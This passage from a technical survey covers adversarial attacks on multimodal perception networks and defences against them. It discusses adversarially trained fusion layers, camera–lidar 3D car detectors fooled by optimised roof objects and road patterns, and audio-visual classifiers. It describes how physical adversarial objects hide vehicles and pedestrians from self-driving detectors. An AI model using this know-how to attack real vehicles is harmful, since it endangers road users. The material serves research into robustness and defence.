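When there are three sources, the odd-one-out network can identify the attacked one because the two clean ones still agree. If the only sources are a camera and a lidar, the network can detect only that they disagree, and an attack on either sensor could have caused the same disagreement. The same input would then have the label "lidar" in some training examples and "camera" in others, so more training does not help the network tell which sensor was attacked.

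A network with two sources could still check each source for signs of tampering, such as unusually large features. But these signs would be absent if the attacker chose features that resemble those of a real scene. The odd-one-out network's lower accuracy on kitchen videos suggests that it relies on comparing sources, because unusual features within one source would be just as easy to detect when the sources share little. This evidence is indirect, since the tasks also differ in their branches and attack budgets.

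Even three sources help only if the clean ones share enough information. In kitchen videos, an attack on the picture leaves motion and sound clean. Chopping vegetables produces movement and noise in the same rhythm, but picking up a plate may make no sound. If motion and sound carry different information, the network cannot use one to confirm the other.

Attacks on several sources at once need more sources and more fusion operations. To allow for attacks on up to $m$ of $k$ sources, the layer would need one operation for each set of sources it might have to leave out:

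$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{k}{j}.$$

Handling an attack on one of three sources takes four operations. Handling attacks on up to two of five takes 16, and the trainer would also have to compute attacks on each of the ten pairs of sources.

### What freezing saves

Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial training of the whole network takes too many resources for large multimodal models. They support this by reporting the number of parameters trained in each version.

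| Task | Frozen branches | Trained fusion layers | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (KITTI) | 201.1 million | 6.8 million | 3.3% |
| Film reviews (CMU-MOSI) | 253.4 million | 12.3 million | 4.6% |
| Kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens) | 30.8 million | 57.9 million | 65.3% |

Training only the fusion layers therefore greatly reduces the number of trained parameters for two of the tasks, but only slightly for the third. This reduction is also a poor guide to computing time, because PGD still has to send gradients back through a frozen branch to reach the pixels.

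By a rough estimate, freezing the branches reduces computation by only about 15%, even if it removes 97% of the trained parameters. The estimate assumes that three branches of equal size make up nearly all of the network. A forward pass through a branch, sending the gradient back to its input and computing the gradients of its parameters each take one unit of computation. Ten PGD steps against each source then take 60 units, and computing the final clean and attacked features takes another 6. Updating the branches as well would add 12 units, because the trainer would have to send gradients back through each branch and compute its parameter gradients for both its clean and its attacked input. Freezing the branches thus reduces the total from 78 to 66 units.

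Freezing also saves memory. On KITTI, Yang and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which stores a gradient and a running average for every trained parameter. For 201 million parameters at four bytes per number, these take about 1.6 gigabytes. But the attack still requires storing the intermediate results of the attacked branch, which can take much more memory for large images.

Starting with a trained network saves more computation. For the car detector, Yang and colleagues trained each single-source detector for about 500 epochs on clean data and the ordinary fusion layer for about 120, while the adversarial stage took only about 20. This saving does not depend on freezing, because a trainer could also update the whole clean network for 20 epochs. With the branches frozen, training the fusion layers on altered features instead of altered inputs would take even less computation,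 because no gradient would have to pass through the branches. The test with altered features did not measure whether such training would also protect against attacks on the pixels.

### The missing comparison with whole-network training

In the main paper, Yang and colleagues reject adversarial training of the whole network, saying it takes too much computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but they report no experiment with it. Their supplement tests it only on film reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

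| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.8 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
| Whole network, adversarial | 61.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Fusion layers only, odd-one-out defence | 82.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| Reference model without the attacked source | – | 78.6 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

Whole-network training scored 0.4 to 3.8 points higher under attack, but 21 points lower on clean data. These results may not support freezing, though, because the adversarially trained network was more accurate under every attack than on clean data. A worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the attacks tested were not worst-case.

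One possible explanation is that the attacks revealed the correct label. An attacker who knows that a review is positive changes it in a direction that makes it look negative, and a network trained on such changes can learn to recognise that direction. It would then do better on attacked reviews than on clean ones. Training may instead have included too few clean examples, or none. The supplement does not describe the training in enough detail to decide between these explanations. The clean score of 61.2% is also lower than the 75.2% that a network reaches from text alone, so this was probably a poor example of whole-network training. A fair comparison would use the same loss, with its clean term, for both versions.

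Kim and Ghosh compared the two options more thoroughly, but with random noise instead of attacks. In one version, they trained the whole of AVOD, their car detector, on a mixture of clean and noisy data from the start. In the other, they trained it on clean data first, then froze the layers before fusion, to preserve how those layers extract features from clean data, and trained the rest on the mixture. They note that the second version resembles the linear model, in which only the split of the shared weight can change. The table gives average precision at the moderate level. As before, minAP is the lower of the two scores with noise on one sensor.

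| Fusion layer and training | Clean, fusion layers only | Clean, whole network | minAP, fusion layers only | minAP, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, noise on both sensors | 55.8 | 66.7 | 45.7 | 52.7 |
| Mean, worst-source | 65.7 | 67.1 | 53.9 | 62.1 |
| Mean, alternating | 72.0 | 67.6 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Latent ensemble, noise on both sensors | 65.4 | 64.8 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Latent ensemble, worst-source | 67.2 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
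| Latent ensemble, alternating | 67.5 | 66.4 | 52.1 | 55.5 |

Training the whole detector gave a higher minAP than training only the fusion layers in all six comparisons at the moderate level and all twelve at the easy and hard levels. The gain ranged from 0.2 points to more than nine. With the latent ensemble layer, alternating training of the fusion layers alone did not raise minAP at the moderate level above the undefended detector's 54.0%. Training only the fusion layers, however, gave the better clean score in four of the six moderate-level comparisons, and with mean fusion and alternating training it almost matched the undefended detector's 72.7%.

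Kim and Ghosh conclude that the layers before fusion matter for robustness. Part of the difference between the two versions could also come from the training schedule, because one was trained on noisy data from the start and the other only in a later stage. A branch can also learn to average out random noise, but averaging does not help against an attack that shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Training the branches may therefore help less against an attack than against random noise, or reduce clean accuracy more.

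Neither comparison settles the choice for a network with several sources under real attacks. Freezing the branches looks best when there are at least three sources and their information overlaps a lot, as on KITTI, because the network then loses little by discarding one. With two sources, or with sources that mostly complement each other, the branches themselves have to become robust.

### Adapters and partial training since 2025

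Newer work mostly starts from large pretrained networks and trains a small part of them. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* freezes each source's encoder and adds a small network, or head, after it. The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's output on clean data, then trains on attacked inputs computed in advance. Training takes less than three hours per source on one consumer graphics card, except for video, which takes about 16 hours. The method skips the most computationally intensive part of adversarial training, which is generating new attacks as the network learns, so the head doesn't train on attacks tailored to its current weaknesses.

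Some of the results are implausibly good. With one of the losses, stronger attacks seemed to help the network: accuracy on thermal images was 74.5% on clean data, 93.0% at a budget of 2/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. This could happen if the test attacks, like those in training, targeted the original network. The task has only two classes, person and background, so an attack that pushes every person towards "background" leaves a pattern that a head can learn to reverse, whereas an attack on the head itself would not leave such a pattern.

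The results on ordinary photographs are more plausible and much weaker. On ImageNet, accuracy under an attack of 8/255 rose only from 0.3% to about 5% with either of two losses. At 2/255 it was 14.5% with the better loss, whereas classifiers with every layer trained adversarially reach more than 55% at 4/255. The networks and tests differ, but the gap suggests that an encoder trained on clean images passes on few features that survive an attack. The head also cannot use another source instead, because the network classifies each input by itself. The paper acknowledges that frozen encoders may not be enough if an attack badly corrupts their output.

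Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also trains few parameters, but it can change the features inside a branch. It keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W=W_0+\alpha AB.$$

For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 16,384 entries, about 1.6% of the roughly one million in the original matrix. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains such matrices in CLIP on attacked images, using only a few examples, and finds better robustness to FGSM and PGD than with ordinary LoRA. Training a small number of parameters can therefore still change the network's features.

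For assistants that answer questions about images, researchers often do the opposite of Yang and colleagues and train only the branch that the attacker can reach. *AdPO* (2025) runs a complete vision-language model during training but updates only the image encoder. It trains the encoder with a language model of only 450 million parameters, then moves it to larger systems. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains CLIP's image encoder once and inserts it into other models. One part of its loss keeps the features of an attacked image close to those that the original encoder computes for the clean image, so the language model can use them without retraining. Training the image encoder makes sense for these systems because a question like "What colour is the car?" does not contain the answer, so a network that ignored an attacked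 image would have to guess.

A branch can also contain both trained and frozen layers. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that robustness and clean accuracy depend partly on layers at different depths of an adversarially trained vision-language model. Its method, R-Adapt, uses this to improve robustness on 18 benchmarks with little loss of clean accuracy. If the same is true of camera and lidar branches, a trainer could make a few layers of each branch robust, freeze the others and still use fusion layers that give less weight to a corrupted source. No published study seems to have tested this combination against single-source attacks.

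## Camera–lidar 3D object detectors

A 3D object detector estimates each car's position, size and heading on the road instead of drawing a box in the image. To combine camera and lidar data, it has to match pixels to places. An attacker can exploit this matching because two places fifty metres apart may be only a few pixels apart in the image. Tu and colleagues adversarially trained such a detector against an object that both sensors register. With an added denoising step, the training prevented most missed vehicles and hardly lowered accuracy on clean inputs, but it removed only about a third of the false detections.

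### Matching pixels to places

Suppose a lidar point lies $X$ metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and $Z$ metres ahead. An ideal camera records it in the pixel column

$$u=u_0+F\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $u_0$ is the middle column and $F$ is the focal length in pixels. The row follows from the point's height in the same way. A detector can use these formulas to look up the image features at that pixel and attach them to the lidar point.

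MMF, the detector Tu and colleagues tested, has one branch for the front camera and one for the lidar. It projects the image features into 3D space, joins them with the lidar features and predicts boxes on a bird's-eye-view map of the scene.

Newer detectors match the sources in other ways. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) sorts these methods by whether they align the features before joining them. Two detectors, both named BEVFusion, one from MIT and one from Peking University, convert the camera images into a bird's-eye view and join it with the lidar's. The conversion requires an estimate of the distance at each pixel, and a wrong estimate moves the pixel's features towards or away from the car. TransFusion and DeepInteraction instead use attention, computing for each candidate object how much weight to give the features at different places in the image.

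Because projection divides by $Z$, a small object can cause an error far away. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the right edge of an altered object is 0.8 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead, so that it appears 80 pixels from the middle of the image. A lidar point 5.4 metres to the same side and 60 metres ahead projects to 90 pixels from the middle. The two are about 50 metres apart on the road but only 10 pixels apart in the image. Each image feature summarises a patch of pixels, so the feature that the detector attaches to the distant point may include part of the object. If the attacker has made that feature resemble a car, the detector may place a car 60 metres away.

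Errors can also spread after the projection, because later layers combine features from different parts of the map. In *SABER* (2025), a printed object visible only on the right-hand side also disturbed detections on the left in BEVDet, a detector that builds its bird's-eye view from six cameras and has no lidar. According to *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), bird's-eye-view maps cover the whole space around the car and so contain redundant features that an attacker can corrupt.

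### One object for every vehicle

Tu and colleagues placed a virtual object on the roof of a vehicle and optimised its shape and colours so that the detector would miss that vehicle or report others that did not exist. The object could extend up to 0.8 metres from its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. Cao and colleagues altered only the shape of their traffic cone.

For each scene, a program estimated where the roof was and inserted the object into both inputs. It traced the laser beams to find where they would hit the object, and drew the object into the image with simulated sunlight. It also removed any laser points or pixels that something nearer would hide. Both simulations were differentiable, so gradients could flow from the detector's output back through the image and the scan to the object's shape and colours.

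The attacker does not need to know the scene in advance, because the same object has to work on every vehicle in a dataset. There were 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, which a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

An attack succeeded if the detector missed a vehicle it had found before, or reported a new vehicle where there was none. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last three columns are for XENITH.

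| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI, either error | Vehicle missed | False detection | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2 | 23.8 | 10.7 | 32.6 |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random object) | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Camera and lidar | Image | 28.4 | 42.8 | 10.8 | 49.6 |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7 | 43.2 | 11.8 | 49.8 |

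Adding a camera made the detector more robust to objects optimised against the lidar but more vulnerable overall. On XENITH, such objects succeeded in 32.6% of cases against the lidar-only detector and 15.3% against the fused one. But objects optimised against the image succeeded in 49.6% of cases against the fused detector, and optimising them against the lidar as well barely raised that rate.

These are not quite single-source attacks. When Tu and colleagues optimised the object against the image alone, they blocked the gradients from the lidar branch but still inserted the object into both inputs. The lidar scan therefore changed too, although they had not optimised this change to mislead the lidar branch.

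An object optimised on one dataset was much less effective on the other. The KITTI object succeeded in 16.9% of cases on XENITH, and the XENITH object in 18.2% of cases on KITTI. Tu and colleagues attributed this to differences in image resolution and hardware.

### Training against an object that keeps changing

Ordinary adversarial training computes a new perturbation for every batch. That would take far too long here, because an effective object needs many updates and each update requires simulating both sensors. Tu and colleagues instead kept one object throughout training and updated it five times for every detector update. If each update takes one forward and one backward pass, a training step takes six of each. If a new object needed 1,000 updates to become effective, creating one for every step would take 1,001 of each.

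The method borrows from free adversarial training, but there each perturbation belongs to one batch of images, while this object belongs to no particular scene. The training problem is approximately

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{o}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_c,x_l,y)}\Big[L\big(f(R_c(x_c,o),\,R_l(x_l,o);\theta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $o$ is the object's shape and colours, and $R_c$ and $R_l$ insert it into the image and the scan. The formula in the paper has the maximum inside the average, which would allow a different object for every scene. Since the algorithm keeps a single object, the maximum belongs outside.

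Tu and colleagues also tried feature denoising, which adds blocks to the image branch that average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image. A third defence was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the images. The table gives the results on XENITH in percent.

| Defence | Vehicle missed | Either error | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 49.8 | 84.64 |
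| JPEG compression | 43.2 | 49.6 | 84.52 |
| Adversarial training | 7.8 | 15.0 | about 84.1 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 3.6 | 10.8 | 83.97 |

Compression did not help, probably because the object has to work from many angles and distances and so cannot rely on fine detail. Adversarial training cut the attack's overall success rate by more than two thirds. With both adversarial training and denoising, the object caused errors in 10.8% of cases, close to the 9.2% that a random object caused in the undefended detector.

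The main text does not say whether the final test used a new object, optimised from scratch against the trained detector. If it used the object from training or the one that defeated the undefended detector, the attack success rates may be too low. The detector could have learned to recognise the last few versions of one object and still fail against a quite different one. An adaptive attack with several random starting shapes would test this.

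### Why false detections remained

With denoising, the share of attacks that hid the vehicle fell by 92%, from 43.2% to 3.6%, while the share that created a false detection fell by only 36%, from 11.8% to 7.5%. False detections were involved in about a quarter of the successful attacks on the undefended detector and about 70% of those after training.

Tu and colleagues think many of the distant false detections come from matching pixels to the wrong lidar points. One cause is the size of the image patch behind each feature, as in the example with the point 60 metres away. The other is timing, because a camera captures the whole image at once, while a lidar sweeps around the car and measures some points before the image and others after it. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second and the lidar measures a point 0.05 seconds after the image, the car has turned half a degree in between,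 which is about nine pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A projection that ignores this turn could match an object's pixels to a lidar point far behind the object.

Adversarial training changes the detector's parameters but not the projection formula. When the adversarial object hides the vehicle carrying it from the detector, the lidar still measures the vehicle's body, so the detector can learn to rely on the lidar. But the number of laser points on a surface falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car at 60 metres gets about one thirty-sixth as many as a car at 10 metres. The detector has to recognise distant cars from a few points and the image. If it learned to require stronger lidar evidence, it would presumably miss more real cars at long range.

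Tu and colleagues propose better matching as the remedy. A fusion layer could consider when the lidar measured each point and whether the surrounding points and pixels plausibly belong together. The researchers did not build such a layer, so it is unclear how many of the remaining false detections it would prevent.

### Why the clean cost was so small

Adversarial training lowered clean average precision by about half a point, or 0.7 points with denoising. Whole-image training was far more harmful in other experiments. It lowered the clean score of Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector by up to 45%, and that of their 3D detector, AVOD, by 8%. In *SABER*, the mAP of the camera-only BEVDet also fell by 8%, from 0.309 to 0.284, even though only a tenth of its training data was attacked.

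The most obvious difference between a whole-image attack and an object on a vehicle's roof is how much of the image the attacker can change. An object 1.6 metres wide and one metre high, seen from 20 metres at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, covers 80 by 50 pixels, or 0.2% of a two-megapixel image. The attacker can make those pixels almost any colour but leaves the vehicle's bodywork, wheels and windows unchanged. Training against whole-image attacks makes the detector stop using faint textures that help on clean images, but it can learn to ignore a strange object on a roof and still use them.

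Area can't be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained AVOD on image attacks confined to the boxes around cars, and its clean score still fell by 5%. Those attacks were tailored to each scene, while Tu and colleagues used the same object in every scene. On average, a shared object can't do more damage to a given detector than objects chosen for each scene. It is also easier to learn, because it changes slowly during training and the detector is shown nearly the same object repeatedly.

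The studies also used different data and methods. Wang and colleagues had little training data for their Waymo detectors, which probably worsened the drop in performance on clean data, while XENITH has more than six times as many vehicles as KITTI. Tu and colleagues treated each vehicle as a separate sample, so the other vehicles in a scene presumably remained unaltered and served as clean examples. Their score covers only vehicles, whereas Wang and colleagues' Waymo score averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so the two are not equivalent.

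No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The narrow threat model and the shared object seem the most likely reasons for the small loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and both also limit what the defence protects against. Comparing a whole-image attack, a scene-specific object and a shared object on the same detector and dataset would show how much each factor contributes.

### Camera attacks on newer fusion detectors

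Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion detectors newer than MMF (2019) on nuScenes, a collection of road scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They attacked the camera images but not the lidar scans. In one test, a printed pattern on the road was meant to hide everything nearby. In the other, a pattern on a single vehicle was meant to hide only that vehicle.

The camera is the less important source for these detectors. The first two columns of the table give mAP on clean data for a lidar-only version and the full detector. The third column gives mAP in one scene before and after the road attack, and the last gives the detector's average confidence in the targeted vehicle. Cheng and colleagues count a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.3.

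| Detector | Lidar only | Both sources | Pattern on the road | Pattern on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.66 → 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.66 → 0.11 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.89 → 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.73 → 0.18 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.71 → 0.22 |
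| BEVFusion (Peking) | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.71 → 0.17 |

Cameras add less than one point of mAP to DeepInteraction, yet an attack through them reduced its confidence in the target vehicle from 0.66 to 0.11. A lidar-only version would have been immune. The lidar scan of the vehicle was intact, but the detector failed to use it, much like the undefended networks that Yang and colleagues compared with their reference model. For other objects, mAP changed by an average of only 0.2%.

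Only the two BEVFusion detectors failed when the pattern was on the road. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the image branch. The BEVFusion detectors use a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the image, while DeepInteraction, UVTR and TransFusion use a convolutional network, whose features depend mostly on nearby pixels.

To test this explanation, they retrained the MIT detector with a convolutional image branch and mapped which parts of the image were sensitive to attack. The sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend this type of branch for security, but they report no detection scores under attack for the retrained detector. Even if the change works as intended, it would protect only against patterns in the background. The convolutional detectors in the table were all vulnerable to a pattern on the vehicle.

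The road attack also worked with photographs of a real street. Cheng and colleagues photographed three people crossing a road, with and without a printed pattern in front of them, and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames. The pattern lowered the average detection confidence for the pedestrians from 0.67 to 0.22. The lidar scans came from the original recordings, in which pedestrians stood at similar positions, so the experiment did not test a complete vehicle.

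Which fusion detector is more robust depends on which input is attacked. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, BEVFusion was less robust than TransFusion to altered images but more robust to altered lidar points. When both inputs were altered, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable. Altered images did less damage to the fusion detectors than to camera-only ones.

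Recent detectors are still vulnerable. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, inserted computer-generated figures resembling pedestrians into 50 nuScenes frames. MambaFusion, a recent fusion detector, missed 96% of the figures optimised to evade detection, compared with 20% of ordinary generated ones. BEVFusion missed 98.7% of the same optimised figures, although they were not optimised against it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in camera–radar detectors. All five they tested became less accurate as distortion of the front-camera image increased.

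### Adversarial training since 2023

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues adversarially trained the fusion detectors they attacked. The more recent adversarial training results are for camera-only detectors, which have no clean lidar scan to use when the camera input is attacked.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a paint pattern that hides a car from BEVFormer, which builds a bird's-eye view from several cameras. They then fine-tuned BEVFormer and other networks on 500 simulated samples of the painted car. The first three rows of the table give average precision for versions of BEVFormer. The last two rows are for networks that mark vehicles on a map, and give the overlap between the vehicle's predicted and true areas.

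| Network | Normal paint | Adversarial paint | Adversarial paint, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer, small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer, tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |

The base version recovered almost completely, while the small and tiny versions recovered 44% and 26% of what they had lost. But Lift-Splat-Shoot did better on the adversarially painted car after training than it had on the normal car before, which suggests that training improved more than robustness. These networks first learned from real photographs and then adapted to the simulator for only one epoch, so further training on any simulated cars might have raised their scores.

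The paint pattern also stayed fixed during the fine-tuning, so this was not adversarial training in the strict sense. Lyu and colleagues do not report optimising a new pattern against the fine-tuned networks or measuring how well those networks detect cars with normal paint, so a network that had memorised the one pattern could have produced the same scores.

The experiment in *SABER* is a better test of whether robustness carries over to a different kind of attack. *SABER* fine-tuned BEVDet for two epochs, with 20-step PGD attacks on a tenth of the training data at a budget of 8/255, then placed adversarial objects next to vehicles in the test scenes. The trained detector's mAP fell from 0.237 with the objects in their original, harmless form to 0.147 with the adversarial form, a loss of 38%. The undefended detector's mAP fell by 51%, from 0.263 to 0.130.

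Training on faint changes to whole images therefore gave only a little protection against a conspicuous object. The objects were optimised against the undefended detector, so a new object optimised against the trained one would probably do more damage.

Adversarial training is computationally feasible for large modern networks. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies it to UniAD and VAD, which turn camera images into a planned route. The method perturbs the features passed between the network's modules, such as those for tracking, mapping and planning. With five attack steps per update, training took three epochs for UniAD and ten for VAD on eight high-end graphics processors. An attacker on the road cannot change these internal features directly, so the method guards against a somewhat different threat from a painted car or an object on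 a roof.

*RESBev* (2026) proposes an add-on module for existing bird's-eye-view networks. In tests on nuScenes, the module improved robustness to adversarial attacks and natural corruptions, including some absent from its training. Such a module might be less specific to one threat than adversarial training is.

### Objects that training did not include

Tu and colleagues warn that their defence is specific to the attacks used in training. They trained their detector against one slowly changing object, always on a vehicle's roof and within the same size limits. The detector could have learned to discount unusual shapes above a vehicle, which would not help against a pattern on the vehicle's rear or on the road.

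The pedestrian figures of Li and colleagues would be harder to train against. A language model altered their shape and clothing by editing short descriptions, guided only by the detectors' outputs, and a penalty kept their shape close to that of real pedestrians. A detector can safely learn to ignore a strange object on a roof, but it must never ignore a person with unusual clothes or luggage. Training would therefore have to teach it to recognise the figures as pedestrians, which is more like adding rare examples to the training data than filtering out an attack.

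Training on several kinds of object would protect against more attacks but require more computation. The schemes for choosing among sources would also apply here. A trainer could alternate between a roof object, a road pattern and a painted vehicle, or train on whichever currently causes the highest loss. Keeping one object of each kind and updating it throughout training, as Tu and colleagues did with a single kind, would avoid having to restart any of them from scratch. None of the studies above tests training on several kinds of object with a camera–lidar detector.

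### Production vehicles

None of these studies reports that a company adversarially trains the detectors in its vehicles. Tu and colleagues did their work at Uber's self-driving unit, but they do not say whether any vehicle used the trained detector. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers lidar-only detectors, still recommends including adversarial examples in the training data for future models.

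Production systems may also differ from the detectors in these experiments. According to Cheng and colleagues, most developers of self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. When Cheng and colleagues examined them, two publicly available driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, ran a separate detector for each sensor and then combined the detections. With this design, an altered image cannot corrupt the lidar's detections, but if the lidar detects a car and the camera does not, the system still has to resolve the conflict. Apollo gave the lidar more weight, which limits the harm from a camera attack. Cheng and colleagues think this weighting is also why an earlier attack on the lidar alone succeeded against Apollo.

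## Networks that combine sound and video

A network that recognises what is happening in a video can use both the picture and the soundtrack. Someone chopping wood can be seen and heard, so the two sources share information, as a camera and a lidar do. Adversarial training on video takes a lot of computation because the trainer has to compute perturbations for every frame of every clip. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed VARMAT, reduce this computation by using the same perturbation on neighbouring frames. Their networks withstood attacks on both sources at once slightly better than networks trained with earlier methods, but the team did not test the defended networks against attacks on either source alone.

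### Which source the network depends on

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an ordinary network uses each source. They trained it on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of ten-second clips of activities such as tap dancing and ripping paper, and then masked up to 30% of each clip. Masking the picture lowered accuracy by up to 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound. When they masked less than 20% of each clip, the network still classified at least half the clips correctly, which suggests that much of the information in a clip is repeated over time.

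Masking the sound and video at the same moments did more damage than masking them at different moments. When the gaps fall at different times, the network always has at least one of the sound and the picture of the axe.

Other networks trained on the same dataset depend on their sources quite differently. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD attacks on one source. The first row comes from Tian and Xu, discussed earlier, and the second from *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022). The third is the ordinary network from the CRMT experiments.

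| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | 72.4 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 |
| Yang and colleagues (CRMT) | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 |

An attack on the sound severely harmed two of the networks but not the third. The attack budgets and dataset versions differ, but the networks' video branches probably matter too. Tian and Xu's network receives a single video frame with the sound, while Li and colleagues' network has a strong video branch that also processes movement.

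The labels can also affect how much a network relies on each source. Li and colleagues trained a similar network on AudioSet, about two million video clips labelled with 527 types of sound event. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.427 to 0.310 under an attack on the sound and to 0.339 under an attack on the picture. The dataset alone does not determine which source is dominant, so a trainer who wants to protect that source has to test each network to identify it.

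### Earlier defences

The first studies were mainly about how to combine the sources. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), an attack on the sound lowered the mean average precision (mAP) on AudioSet from 0.41 to 0.07 for an early-fusion network and from 0.44 to 0.27 for a late-fusion network. Two networks that combined the sources at a stage between early and late fusion scored 0.19 and 0.21 under attack. None of these networks had adversarial training.

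Tian and Xu built a defence without adversarial training, because it cannot cover every perturbation strength and the network may fail against those left out. An extra loss term pushes apart a clip's sound and picture features, which is meant to make the features of each class more compact within each source. The network also stores features from clean training clips in a memory bank and approximates the features of each new input as a combination of a few stored ones, which should remove changes that do not resemble clean data.

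The next table gives their results, in percent, on MIT-MUSIC, a set of videos of people playing instruments. PCL is an existing defence that groups the features of each class more tightly.

| Defence | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| PCL | 83.7 | 81.7 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Tian and Xu | 90.4 | 73.1 | 53.9 | 42.3 |

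PCL seems to owe much of its score to ignoring the sound. Its accuracy hardly changed when the sound was attacked, and a network given only the picture also scored 81.7% on clean videos. Tian and Xu's defence improved all four scores, but the test set has only 104 videos, so each video changes accuracy by about one percentage point. They also used a single-step attack, FGSM. In their tests of undefended networks, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered accuracy under joint attack from 15.4% to zero, so the defended network might also do much worse under PGD.

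Li and colleagues' 2022 study compared adversarial training with mix-up, a cheaper method that trains on blends of two clips. For clips with sound $x_a$ and $x_a'$, video $x_v$ and $x_v'$, and labels $y$ and $y'$, the blend is

$$\tilde x_a=\alpha x_a+(1-\alpha)x_a',\qquad \tilde x_v=\alpha x_v+(1-\alpha)x_v',\qquad \tilde y=\alpha y+(1-\alpha)y'.$$

Blending a siren with a barking dog at $\alpha=0.7$ gives a clip labelled 70% siren and 30% dog. Li and colleagues blended only classes whose examples lie close together in feature space, but where the network misclassifies more than half of the points between two examples of the same class. Training on blends is meant to smooth the boundaries around these classes. It needs no PGD steps, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

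| Training on AudioSet | Clean mAP | mAP under joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 |
| Adversarial | 0.397 | 0.199 |

Mix-up gained three times as much under attack as adversarial training and lost almost nothing on clean clips. Adversarial training did slightly better under attack when measured by the area under the ROC curve, at 0.900 compared with 0.891. On Kinetics-Sounds, mix-up raised accuracy under joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2%, but Li and colleagues give no result for adversarial training there. They attacked the sound and the picture separately only in undefended networks, so neither method has a score for single-source attacks.

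### One perturbation for several frames

Adversarial training on video takes far more computation than on single images. Suppose a ten-second clip has 80 frames and the network processes each frame separately. Ten PGD steps then take 800 forward and backward passes through the picture branch, and the parameter update takes another 80.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of frames in the attack:

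1. They divide the clip into segments at random.
2. In each segment, they sample some of the frames, and likewise some of the time slices of the sound.
3. They compute one perturbation per source that raises the average loss over the sample.
4. They add this perturbation to every frame or slice in the segment, then update the network on the whole altered clip.

Sampling one frame in five would cut the attack on the 80-frame clip from 800 passes to 160, and the total, including the update, from 880 to 240. The real saving is smaller because the method makes several copies of each sampled frame, altered by scaling, blurring or similar changes, to find perturbations that work more generally. With five copies of each frame, there would be no saving.

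Free adversarial training reuses a perturbation when it replays the same batch, and Tu and colleagues reused one object across different road scenes. Here the reuse is between moments of one clip, and it works best when those moments are similar. For a single pixel, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss in frame $t$. For small changes, the largest increases in loss from separate perturbations and from a shared one are

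$$\epsilon\sum_t|g_t|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\epsilon\,\Big|\sum_t g_t\Big|.$$

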